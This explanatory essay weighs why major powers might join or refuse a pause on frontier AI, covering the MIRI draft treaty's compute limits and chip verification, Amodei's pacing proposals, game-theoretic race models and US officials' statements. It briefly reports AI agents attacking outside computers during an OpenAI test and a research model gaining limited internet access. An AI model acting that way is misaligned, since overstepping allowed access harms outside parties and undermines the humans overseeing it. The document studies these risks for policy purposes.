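# Why major powers join or refuse a pause on frontier AI before most countries back one

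## What would a country commit to by joining a pause early?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building their successors. Companies in the United States and China do most of that work. Since at least 2023 some researchers, and more recently some heads of those companies, have asked governments to slow or stop this work for a while. A pause is a commitment to stop training or developing AI beyond a stated limit, for a set time or until stated conditions are met. An early joiner is a state that commits before most others do.

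The main fear behind these requests is loss of control, meaning that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions. Engineers build a modern AI system by running an automated process that adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers, sometimes trillions, rather than by writing its behaviour line by line. Nobody can tell from those numbers how the system will act in a situation unlike its training. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California non-profit, conclude in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that developers are not on track to make far more capable systems safe in time. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction if AI comes to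 outperform people at every task.

In the summer of 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) attacked outside computers during a test at OpenAI, and other companies had milder incidents of the same sort. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, gave the OpenAI incident as one of two reasons for wanting to slow down. His other reason was that AI now helps build the next generation of AI, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, and that progress had sped up drastically since about that summer.

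Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023 because researchers could learn little about dangerous models from the weak ones available that year. He likens it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models are worth studying, and that an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk. Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last decades, since nobody knows how hard the problem is. They and Amodei agree that the world needs more time, but they want very different things from a government.

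### Stopping, slowing, and who has to do it

Pacing means deliberately slowing, but not stopping, improvements in AI capabilities. In Amodei's version, companies would keep training models but spend longer on safeguards, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, splits pacing into two parts. The first is to specify the thresholds at which automated AI research would pose severe risks. The second is to use incentives to push any company that crosses one to move resources from the riskiest research into safety work or into spreading existing AI. Fist and colleagues are not certain that the benefits of pacing would outweigh the downsides, but they recommend preparing for it anyway.

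Holding a finished model back for longer tests is a different commitment. It delays the public release while capabilities inside the company keep growing, as ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out.

A pause also would not switch off the AI that people use now. Training builds a model, and running the finished model, which engineers call inference, could continue during a pause. In Astral Codex Ten's satirical dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, the pro-pause character makes this point, but the opponent ignores it and keeps attacking a unilateral pause, in which one country stops and its rivals do not.

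Almost nobody proposes halting alone. The dialogue quotes the campaign group Pause AI, which asks for an international pause under a treaty that China also signs, and the researcher David Krueger, who wants company leaders to agree first, then the United States and China, and then everyone else. Scher and colleagues also reject a unilateral halt on practical grounds. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. More people defend slowing alone. ChinaTalk concludes that American regulation without a Chinese agreement is more compatible with keeping the US lead than many people think, partly because Chinese developers gain so much from following close behind American ones.

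A bilateral deal would bind Washington and Beijing. It would provide more time, but not an unlimited amount. Scher and colleagues estimate that the next closest developer elsewhere would probably catch up within a couple of years. One of the two governments also has to make the first offer, and the other will tend to think less of it because it came from an adversary, a bias called reactive devaluation. In a wider coalition, a group of states stops and uses its influence to bring in or hold back the rest. A near-universal treaty would bind almost every country and would presumably take longest to assemble. Its drafters can protect the first to sign with a minimum participation clause, under which obligations begin only when a stated number or set of states has joined, so a government that signs early does not have to stop until then.

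How much protection a government needs against cheating depends on whether it would keep to a pause if it were sure the other side would too. In an assurance game, each side prefers to cooperate only if the other does, so the main obstacle is doubt, which good inspections can greatly reduce. Inspections are not enough in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by not cooperating whatever the other does, even though both would prefer joint cooperation to none. Leaders then also need penalties or rewards large enough to make complying the better choice.

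### The MIRI draft, clause by clause

Scher and colleagues drafted a full agreement (latest version dated 17 November 2025), which is the best place to see what a strict pause would require of a state. They present it as an illustration, noting that they are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law and that its numbers are best guesses.

The draft aims to prevent superintelligence, which usually means AI far more capable than humans. (Since September 2026 the Trump administration has also used "Super Intelligence", or SI, for all AI.) Its legal definition is narrower, covering only an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Because nobody knows how close to such an AI it is safe to get, each state would also give up activities that materially advance towards it.

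The United States and China would run the agreement as the first, and initially the only, members of an Executive Council that decides by consensus. A technical body under the council would track chips, review training and propose changes to the limits, and either country could veto its proposals. The body's head could tighten a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. Other countries that joined early would take on the same duties but have no vote unless the council chose to expand. Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement as a reflection of who matters in AI, and they leave the final membership to negotiation.

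The main duty concerns training runs, which the draft measures in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps the computers perform.

| Size of the training run | What the state must ensure |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | Nothing; the developer needs no approval |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | An advance report, listed techniques only, and written consent from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
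| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | No such run, unless the technical body makes an exception, for instance for medical technology |
| Above 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | No such run |

The limit on training computation is low, at 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and between 50 and 100 models had passed the limit by mid-2025. A country that joined would therefore be stepping back from the frontier, although the word "pause" suggests staying in place. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, while computation can at least be counted.

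A leader may find the rules for medium-sized models harder to accept than the ban. An American company that wanted to train such a model in the United States would need the signature of an on-site Chinese inspector, and a Chinese company would need an American inspector's. A developer in any other country that joined would need both signatures. That developer would also have to hand over its training code and give the technical body supervised access to its data.

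A ceiling on computation would become less effective over time, however, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. On that trend, a training run at the ceiling in three years would match one that takes 27 times as much computation today. A single invention can bring a larger, sudden drop. The transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. So each state would also have to ban research that makes general AI more capable, along with research that would undermine the inspections. Perhaps thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such work. Governments would check on them through interviews, whistleblower programmes and ordinary intelligence gathering. Scher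 and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea" but see no way to avoid it.

Verification, or checking that each party keeps the agreement, relies mostly on tracking chips, because frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips that few firms can make. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each state would have to find every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) and place it in a declared facility open to inspection. It would also have to update its register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Owners could keep their property, and large data centres could stay where they are.

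The figure of 16 chips follows from the training limits. A cluster of that size needs about a week to reach 10²² FLOP, where monitoring begins, and would have to run continuously for about two years to reach the level at which training is banned. A country would need a larger cluster to gain much by cheating. Scher and colleagues think a data centre with 100,000 H100s is hard to hide and that intelligence services could probably find one a tenth that size. For smaller sites, the system relies on each country's own police and regulators, with foreign inspectors watching them. Scher and colleagues write that if declarations were voluntary, each power would assume the other was hiding chips.

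Members would also have to deny AI chips, and the equipment to make them, to countries that stay out. Each member would have to help, or at least not hinder, reasonable measures to stop outsiders from building superintelligence. These would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and, if those failed, move on to other ways of disrupting a project. An early joiner might therefore be drawn into a confrontation with a state that never agreed to the pause. The draft also offers inducements to join, including security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but Beijing disputes its status, so the draft borrows an arrangement from nuclear inspections under which Taiwan accepts the rules without being a party.

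These terms affect countries differently. A state with no frontier developers gives up little and gains a supply of chips that countries outside the agreement lose. The United States gives up its lead, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. They also list other drawbacks, including lost benefits from better AI, the risk that inspectors steal secrets, losses for industry and financial markets, and some danger that governments abuse their new surveillance powers. They accept these drawbacks because they think the current race is worse.

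The restrictions would have no fixed end date and would last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. The suggested signs of that are demanding: a research field with a years-long record of solving the problem of making AI do what people intend, an established consensus that the methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a single globally monitored project to continue development cautiously. Leaders could add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. A government that joined could not tell its voters how long the pause would last, and it would have to decide jointly with its main rival when to relax the limits.

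Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for these commitments does not exist. They propose reaching them in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building, so a country that joined early would commit to much less at first.

### What the milder proposals ask

The best-known proposals of 2026 would require less. In June, Anthropic called for a verifiable way to pause and said it would expect to slow or pause its own work if other developers verifiably did so. Anthropic is a company rather than a country, but its preference is that of a player in an assurance game, who would cooperate if others did. This position requires no sacrifice until someone builds a way to check whether developers have slowed or paused.

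A letter of 28 July, *Pacing the Frontier*, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for slowing AI, so that the option would exist if AI began to improve itself faster than people could follow. The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and they admitted that no company or country would do so unilaterally. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported that they all worked at leading AI companies and included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and that Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the letter. A government that signed up to the letter would commit to paying for research and starting some diplomacy, but not to limiting its own developers.

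Amodei's September essay goes further and proposes three steps. First, each frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators lasting access, much like an employee's, to check its safety practices. Anthropic committed to this immediately, and Amodei asked governments to require it of the others. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government help, because competition law can prevent rivals from agreeing to slow down. Third, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, above all China's.

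The third step is the one that would bind states to each other. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* counts four ascending levels in it, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* gives their content:

1. a ban on AI assistance for biological weapons;
2. testing of powerful models before release, for dangers in cybersecurity and biology and for signs that a model acts against its makers' intentions;
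3. an agreed "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement;
4. a full pause, which Amodei considers unlikely because checking compliance would be extremely difficult.

A state could accept the first two levels and keep its whole frontier programme. The speed limit is the first level that would restrain that programme, but compliance is hard to measure. Amodei models the limit on SALT, the arms talks in which the United States and the Soviet Union froze their numbers of missile launchers. The New Indian Express objects that satellites can be used to count missiles, while a data centre training its successor looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. This objection has force against any limit on a rate of improvement. It has less force against the MIRI draft, which limits quantities that inspectors can count inside the data centre, but those inspections make the agreement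 far more intrusive.

Amodei would meanwhile keep US export controls, which limit sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. He argues that a wider American lead over the next three to five years would leave more room to negotiate limits later. So China would be joining an arrangement whose sponsor intends to stay ahead of China.

By November, Amodei had made his position on a pause plainer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" because, he argues, authoritarian states must not build it first, its benefits are great and safe development is possible. He proposes that American law include risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Amodei mostly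 asserts, rather than argues, that good practice and moderate caution can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The choice between pacing and a pause depends largely on whether that claim is true. Pacing is enough if careful engineering can make superintelligence safe, but if nobody yet knows how to do that, slowing down only postpones the danger unless researchers find out how in the time gained.

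### When a company stops by itself

OpenAI has twice halted some of its own work. On 18 August 2026 it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, Axios reported that month. According to OpenAI's own November document, *Managing frontier AI risk*, it also paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model had gained limited internet access.

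In response to the July letter, the former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky complained that the companies "could just stop." OpenAI did so in these pauses, for a couple of weeks at a time, but it alone decided what to halt, for how long and when to resume. Its competitors had no duty to wait, and no foreign government had a right to inspect.

A state can make its commitment legally binding on every developer in its territory and extend it to its own military and intelligence projects, which no company controls. It can offer restraint in exchange for another state's, and admit inspectors to prove that it has kept its word. A leader who commits publicly also takes on an audience cost, the support a leader loses at home for breaking a public commitment or backing down. That risk gives other governments more reason to believe the promise and the leader more reason to hesitate before making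 it.

As of 6 December 2026, no major power has committed itself to a pause, whether alone, with its chief rival or in a coalition. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, from September 2026, is voluntary, though Amodei credits it with encouraging steps across the industry similar to his embedded evaluators. Washington and Beijing have both rejected his call for pacing, according to Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, but they have planned a dialogue on AI safety.

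## Why might a leader who fears AI still decline to pause first?

A government can take the danger of frontier AI seriously and still refuse to stop before its rivals do. In July 2026, as staff at the leading AI companies signed the *Pacing the Frontier* letter, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* gave the usual explanation that everyone might be safer if all slowed down together, but a company or country that slowed alone would risk defeat. Slightly different odds could change these incentives, so that two rival governments would both be glad to stop if they trusted each other, or would each stop regardless of what the other did.

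### A two-state illustration

Take two evenly matched states that each decide once, without seeing the other's decision, whether to race or to pause. The numbers below are an illustration and do not estimate anything. Winning the race is worth W to a state, and losing it costs L. A catastrophe costs both states C, whichever of them causes it. Its probability is q if one state races and p if both do. If both pause, each gets 0. The other outcomes work out as follows:

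- A state that races alone wins unless there is a catastrophe, so it gets (1−q)W − qC.
- A state that pauses alone loses the race and still suffers any catastrophe its rival causes, so it gets −(1−q)L − qC.
- If both race, each has an even chance of winning and gets (1−p)(W−L)/2 − pC.

Let W and L both be 10 and C be 100, so a catastrophe is ten times as bad as losing. The table gives one state's payoff for three pairs of probabilities.

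| | q = 0.05, p = 0.10 | q = 0.15, p = 0.20 | q = 0.15, p = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It races alone | 4.5 | −6.5 | −6.5 |
| It pauses alone | −14.5 | −23.5 | −23.5 |
| Both race | −10 | −20 | −25 |
| Type of game | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game | Pausing is always better |

At the lowest risks, each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Racing gives it a payoff of 4.5 instead of 0 if the rival pauses, and −10 instead of −14.5 if the rival races. Both states therefore race and get −10, though both would prefer the 0 they would get by pausing together, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

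With q at 0.15 and p at 0.20, a state whose rival pauses does better by 6.5 if it pauses too. If the rival races, the state does slightly better by racing (−20) than by pausing (−23.5), a difference of 3.5. This is the assurance game. Pausing is therefore the better choice only if the chance that the rival pauses exceeds 35%.

If p rises to 0.25 and nothing else changes, a state does better by pausing whatever its rival does. The second racer now adds ten percentage points of risk instead of five, while the risk from a lone racer and the harm from losing stay the same. With W and L equal, a state that pauses while its rival races avoids an expected loss of (p−q)C but takes on one of (1−q)L. In the assurance game, it avoids 5 and takes on 8.5, so racing is better. In the last column, it avoids 10 and takes on the same 8.5, so pausing is better.

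A leader can be very afraid of AI and still race. Suppose a catastrophe is 50% likely if one state races and no more likely if both do. A state facing a rival that will race regardless then gets −50 by racing and −55 by pausing. To decide whether to pause, its leader needs to know how much of the danger would go away if their own country stopped, as well as how dangerous AI is.

The overall level of danger matters because it determines whether a joint pause would hold once both states had joined. At these stakes, racing against a paused rival stops being worthwhile when q passes about 9%.

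An early joiner usually pauses in public, so a rival can see the pause before deciding what to do. In an assurance game, that should make going first safe, because the rival does best to pause too if it believes the pause is real. In a prisoner's dilemma, the rival does best to keep going. A leader who thinks the risk from one country racing alone is 15% may face a rival who thinks it is 5%, and can't easily find out. I expect doubt about the rival to matter more to a cautious leader than doubt about AI itself, because no laboratory can measure a rival's real estimate of the risk.

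### Where the published models disagree

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the early model that later ones build on, in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses how much safety work to do, and the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner causes a disaster with a probability equal to the share of precautions it skipped. When capability and safety range over the same scale, and nobody knows how capable anyone is, two bitterly hostile teams produce a 50% chance of disaster, and five such teams produce an 80% chance. Halving the hostility between two teams removes the risk. Publishing everyone's capabilities raises the risk for two bitterly hostile teams from 50% to 67%, because a leader with a close rival cuts its precautions to stay ahead.

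The figures for bitterly hostile teams depend heavily on the assumption that a rival's victory is exactly as bad as a disaster. In the illustration above, the same assumption would cut C from 100 to 10, and racing would then be the better response to a racing rival unless disaster were certain.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), by researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, treats the harm from a disaster separately from the harm of losing the race. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can replace human thinking on most or all tasks of economic or military importance. In the paper's model, two countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk. Exactly one will build AGI first. Coming first is worth A and coming second is worth B.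 A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has a chance x of coming first, where x is below one half. If either country accelerates, both suffer the same harm, c.

Accelerating against a careful rival therefore brings an expected gain of (0.5−x)(A−B). If that gain is larger than the shared cost, c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, they are in an assurance game, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game. For example, if A is 100, B is 20 and x is 25%, the gain is 20, and a joint slowdown can hold only if both countries put c above 20.

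The shared cost is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, so p equals q. If a country's rival is already accelerating, holding back cannot reduce the danger, and the country does better by accelerating too, however large c is. No level of fear can produce the last column of the table. Abraham and colleagues list this assumption about cost among their limitations and accept that strategies would change if two accelerated programmes were riskier than one. Their baseline also falls some way short of a pause, because somebody still builds AGI.

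Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach a more hopeful result. Most of them are philosophers at KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and two have posts at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. Their model has four parameters:

- the capability gap between the frontrunner and the laggard;
- the size of the winner's advantage, from nothing to winner-takes-all;
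- the cost of losing control of superintelligence, which can be larger than the value of winning safely;
- the uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence at all.

Roussel and colleagues assume that a state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that a state that wins while pausing has none. They put the median forecast for extinction at around 5% and chose a higher number to cover other disasters, such as a permanent loss of control. The New Indian Express describes the 15% as a survey median, which is not quite right.

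Four outcomes follow. In Safe Harmony both states pause, and in Preemption both race. In Trust both would prefer a joint pause, but each is afraid of pausing while the other races. In Subversion the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races in the hope of overtaking it. For two equally capable states, the formulas in the paper's appendix give these thresholds, with the cost of catastrophe as a multiple of the value of a safe win:

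| Conditions | Pausing pays if the rival pauses | Pausing pays even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, low uncertainty | Cost above 1.6 | Cost above 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, moderate uncertainty | Cost above 0.8 | Cost above 2.2 |
| Loser keeps 30% of the value, low uncertainty | Cost above 0.8 | Cost above 5.9 |

In the top row, both states race if the cost is below 1.6 and both pause if it is above 8.9. Between those values, the outcome depends on whether they trust each other. Uncertainty lowers both thresholds because neither state can be sure that sprinting would win. A smaller prize also lowers them, so a pause is least likely when leaders believe that winning AI is everything.

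Whether a state pauses depends partly on whether it is ahead. If the frontrunner would win 95% of the time when both states behave alike, it pauses however small the harm from a catastrophe, because it expects to win anyway. The laggard pauses only if the harm is above about 3.9, because it would almost certainly lose a careful race.

These results depend on a state being able to pause and still win, which is an odd feature of the model. Under low uncertainty, a pausing state wins about 18% of the time against an equally capable rival that races, and if both states pause, one still wins. The moratorium in Roussel and colleagues' model is therefore closer to careful development than to a halt. This feature also explains why they disagree with RAND. When a pausing state wins, it does so safely, which lowers the overall risk from 15% to about 12%. If a pausing state could never win, the risk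 would be 15% whether or not it paused, and racing would again be the best response to a racing rival, however bad a catastrophe would be. For a government considering a complete stop, RAND's assumption seems closer to the truth on this point, unless two racing programmes are more dangerous than one.

Two programmes mean two chances of an accident, and each pressures the other to hurry. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), the danger depends on how far the most advanced system has run ahead of safety research. Fudenberg and Koh wrote about two companies but think the results might apply to the United States and China. Their findings closely match the three columns of the illustration: when the hazard is low, only racing is stable; when it is intermediate, both racing and pacing are; and when it is high, only pacing is. In the pacing outcome, the leading company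 stops at a chosen distance beyond what safety research can handle, while the other keeps racing until it draws level. The leader can accept being caught because, in the model, only the most advanced system creates risk. On this account, stopping reduces the danger most when the leading country does it, and hardly at all when a country well behind does.

The case for pausing alone weakens as more competitors join the race. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, modelled companies that each bear only part of the risk their speed creates but keep the whole benefit of arriving early. In the paper's illustrative scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two racing companies, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. With three companies, a common rule that slows them all cuts the chance to 6%. If only one company slows to that pace, the risk falls much less,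 because its rivals slow only part of the way. The same logic applies to states, though the numbers do not, so a third country with a serious frontier programme would make a pause by the United States or China alone less effective.

The models also seem to conflict over secrecy. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing rivals' capabilities raises the danger, whereas Fudenberg and Koh found that hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain, because a cheater can build a larger lead before anyone responds. Both can be true, because the effect of information depends on whether there is an agreement. In a race without one, news that a rival is close behind is a reason to cut corners. Once states have agreed to hold back, the same kind of news lets each check that the other is doing so. *Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), models companies that cannot restart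 once they stop and relies on each immediately seeing the other's decision to stop. In that model, the more confident two rational companies are in each other's rationality, the less likely they are to race forever.

These models all leave out a good deal. The RAND and Leuven models treat each country as a single decision-maker, although Roussel and colleagues point out that an American president also has elections to win. The RAND model assumes that both countries have the same information and judge the risks alike. Neither model considers that the second country might do better by copying the first. The models also mostly omit war, which *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) counts as one of three dangers of racing, along with losing the race and losing control of AI. AI capabilities are hard to measure, so two governments may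 both believe they are ahead, and a state that fears a rival's sudden breakthrough may attack first. Including war would make a race look worse. Winning may also bring less than the models assume, since some analysts the paper cites expect countermeasures or espionage to erode any lead.

### Would a state certain of disaster stop alone?

Sceptics can argue that leaders who carry on cannot believe AI would destroy humanity, because leaders who really believed it would stop at once, whatever their rivals did. The illustration can test this argument. The table shows how likely the rival must be to pause before pausing becomes the better choice in the case where stopping is hardest to justify, when a second racer adds no risk and p equals q.

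| Chance of catastrophe if anyone races | Pausing pays if the rival's chance of pausing exceeds |
|---|---|
| 15% | 57% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 100% | 0% |

If a leader is certain that racing will kill everyone, pausing is better as long as there is any chance that the rival will stop too. If the rival is sure to race, everyone dies either way and pausing makes no difference. A leader who sees a 90% risk and no hope of influencing the rival still does marginally better by racing (an expected payoff of −90 against −91). That is a very weak reason to take part in a probable catastrophe, and a 2% chance of the rival pausing would outweigh it. So a leader who races despite a risk this high either thinks the rival is almost certain not to pause or does not really believe the risk is that high.

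In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2025) considers two states deciding whether to deploy AGI first. If AGI goes wrong, both suffer the same loss, whoever deployed it. When a state compares going first with going second, the loss appears on both sides and cancels out, so its size has no effect on the decision. Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a state that doesn't attack can expect to survive, so the prospect of a more destructive war gives it a stronger reason not to start one.

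The cancellation assumes that the rival will deploy if the first state does not. Tan defends this assumption by saying that the RAND model describes a choice made before the race begins, while his describes a race already under way. If the rival might still stop, the size of the catastrophe matters again, as the table above shows.

Even in Tan's equations, a state that was certain AGI would be unsafe would not race to build it. Assuming the loser gets nothing, a state deploys first if the value of the prize, multiplied by the chance that the AGI is safe, is more than the cost of building it. No prize is large enough if that chance is zero, but at 1% the prize only has to be worth more than a hundred times the cost, and many people expect AGI to be worth far more than that. In this model, a state is deterred by having no hope of a good outcome, which is a much rarer belief than thinking the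 outcome will probably be bad.

A leader's main fear may also be that a rival will be careless. Suppose a state thinks its own AGI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 60% chance. If a catastrophe counts as a loss of 100, Tan's formula adds 20 to the value of going first, and a worse catastrophe adds more. Among leaders who think this way, those most afraid of disaster have the strongest motive to hurry. Tan finds this reasoning in public statements by Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who have each justified building advanced AI partly by the danger of leaving it to others. Both sides can believe their own AGI would be safer, though at least one must be wrong.

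Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that racing makes opponents more likely to race, so a state that speeds up because it fears a determined rival may help to create one. They conclude that racing is not in a state's own interest. Most of these models cannot capture this effect because each state chooses only once, at the same time as the other, so their payoff tables understate the case for pausing first.

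### What waiting gains and what it costs

A leader who declines to pause today can still pause next year, and one good reason to wait is to gather evidence. If q might turn out to be 5% or 15%, a leader who learned which would know whether a joint pause could hold at all. Tan notes that investment theory similarly favors delaying a step that is costly and irreversible when its outcome is uncertain, at least in most cases. But a pause of a few months is fairly easy to reverse, while a catastrophe is permanent, so for frontier AI the same theory is a reason to delay the next dangerous training run, provided that the delay does not lose the race.

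*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) examines how long a leading country can safely delay. In its scenario, the follower is six months behind and gets 81% of its initial progress from ideas that spread from the leader. When the leader halts, that source of progress runs out as the gap closes, so the follower needs twelve months to catch up instead of six. A twelve-month pause by the leader alone cuts the chance of a global catastrophe from 80% to 29%, while a joint twelve-month pause cuts it to 27%. If that were right, a leading country could get nearly all the benefit of a one-year pause without any agreement.

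Those figures are uncertain because Gan took the main inputs, which are judgements about an imagined future, from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They also assume that the danger ends for everybody as soon as one country reaches the most advanced AI in the model. Dropping that assumption raises the chance of catastrophe after a joint 24-month pause from 7% to 79%. A country that uses up its twelve-month lead by pausing alone also has less to bargain with afterwards.

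A leader may also wait for better verification. Abraham and colleagues conclude that the United States and China could slow down together only if they had reliable ways to share information and check each other's commitments. In the assurance game, a good inspection system can raise a leader's confidence that the rival will also pause above 35%, the level at which pausing becomes worthwhile. A government that pauses before such a system exists has to trust its rival or rely on its own spies.

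A larger lead may make a rival harder to recruit into a pause, which weakens the case for waiting until one's bargaining position is stronger. The New Indian Express objects that Amodei's plan to widen the American lead through export controls matches Subversion in the Leuven model, and that Subversion ends when the laggard comes to fear catastrophe more, not when it has fewer chips. The model's formulas support this. As the gap grows from nothing to the 95% lead described above, the harm from catastrophe needed to make the laggard pause rises from 1.6 to 3.9 times the value of winning. A wider lead is still useful as insurance against a laggard that refuses to join, because the laggard's chance of beating a frontrunner that has paused falls from 82% to 19%.

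Meanwhile, the chance of a deal may pass. In a version of the RAND model where countries choose again each round, cooperation is easier while AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, because the ordinary returns from careful development count for more. As AGI comes closer, countries are more tempted to race to build it first. Gan finds a related problem when rivals become more evenly matched. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader but was six months behind, it could catch a halted leader in 4.4 months rather than twelve, leaving much less time to discover cheating and respond.

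Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, lists the ways in which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI at all, and grades them by how hard they would be to undo. Barnett, like Scher, works at MIRI. His grades include:

- **Almost impossible to reverse:** better algorithms, new methods of building AI, and the creation or release of catastrophically dangerous models.
- **Difficult to reverse:** the spread of chips to places that governments cannot track, training spread across many small sites, and society's dependence on AI.
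- **Reversible:** the political influence of AI companies, states' refusal to accept inspections, and a lack of enforcement.

Building a dangerous model is the clearest example of a step that is hard to reverse. Training one may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, which inspectors can look for, but a handful of chips can then run it. The best openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Once other governments know that a dangerous model exists, its owner may be unable to prove that every copy is gone. A pause agreed after that point would have to control the use of AI as well as its training, which would require far more intrusive inspections. Delay also gives states time to stockpile chips if they expect a ban.

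A leader who waits is usually waiting for political obstacles to ease, such as a rival's refusal of inspections. Barnett's grading, which is one researcher's judgement, suggests that these obstacles can still ease later, but that most technical changes made in the meantime cannot be undone. He recommends that governments act now to preserve the option of a pause, even if they are not yet convinced they will need one, through measures he thinks would cost relatively little. He also warns that they may not be able to tell when they have lost that option.

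## Why has the United States refused while it believes it is ahead?

The Trump administration has two objections to slowing AI. The first is that the United States can't stop because China won't. The second is that the danger is small enough, or the benefit large enough, that stopping makes no sense whatever China does. Reliable inspections might overcome the first objection, but they would not persuade a president who thinks AI poses little danger.

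Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who also manages relations with China on AI, said on 8 September 2026, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," as quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). He warned the same day that "there is no day after tomorrow" if China wins. He also said that nothing else would matter if China pulled away, which The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race* interpreted as including the large US defence budget.

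"Whoever wins AI, wins," President Trump said on 13 September, the day after Amodei called for a slowdown and won quick support from Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI. WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reports that he also blamed "negative forces" for warning of things he said won't happen. The next day he posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, and that the government already has "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over the companies.

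Vice President JD Vance was more measured, saying on 14 September that the risks concerned the administration, which wanted to "regulate smartly" while staying ahead of China, and that Congress and the White House should ideally agree on the rules. He also distrusted companies that beg for regulation, which he compared to a Trojan horse, as IANS's *Vance questions AI firms’ push for regulation* reported. A day later, Bessent told a House committee that the administration was aiming for "the optimal growth rate" by attending to both innovation and security, according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*.

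Trump left less room for compromise. In a speech to the United Nations that month, he promised to encourage AI, "not rein it in", according to Mint's *Trump is in denial about AI’s danger*. On 26 September, as a three-day summit with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, ended in Washington, Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that others wanted to stop its progress. He put the American lead at a year or more. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he added, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

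Trump sounded softer in November. He told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States in "a deep second position" behind China. *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) reports that when the interviewer asked whether the country should accept the risks of AI to stay ahead, he replied that they were manageable. Later that month, at a summit in Shenzhen, he said of AI that "we have to watch it", but he still opposed any "globalist regulation", VOA reported.

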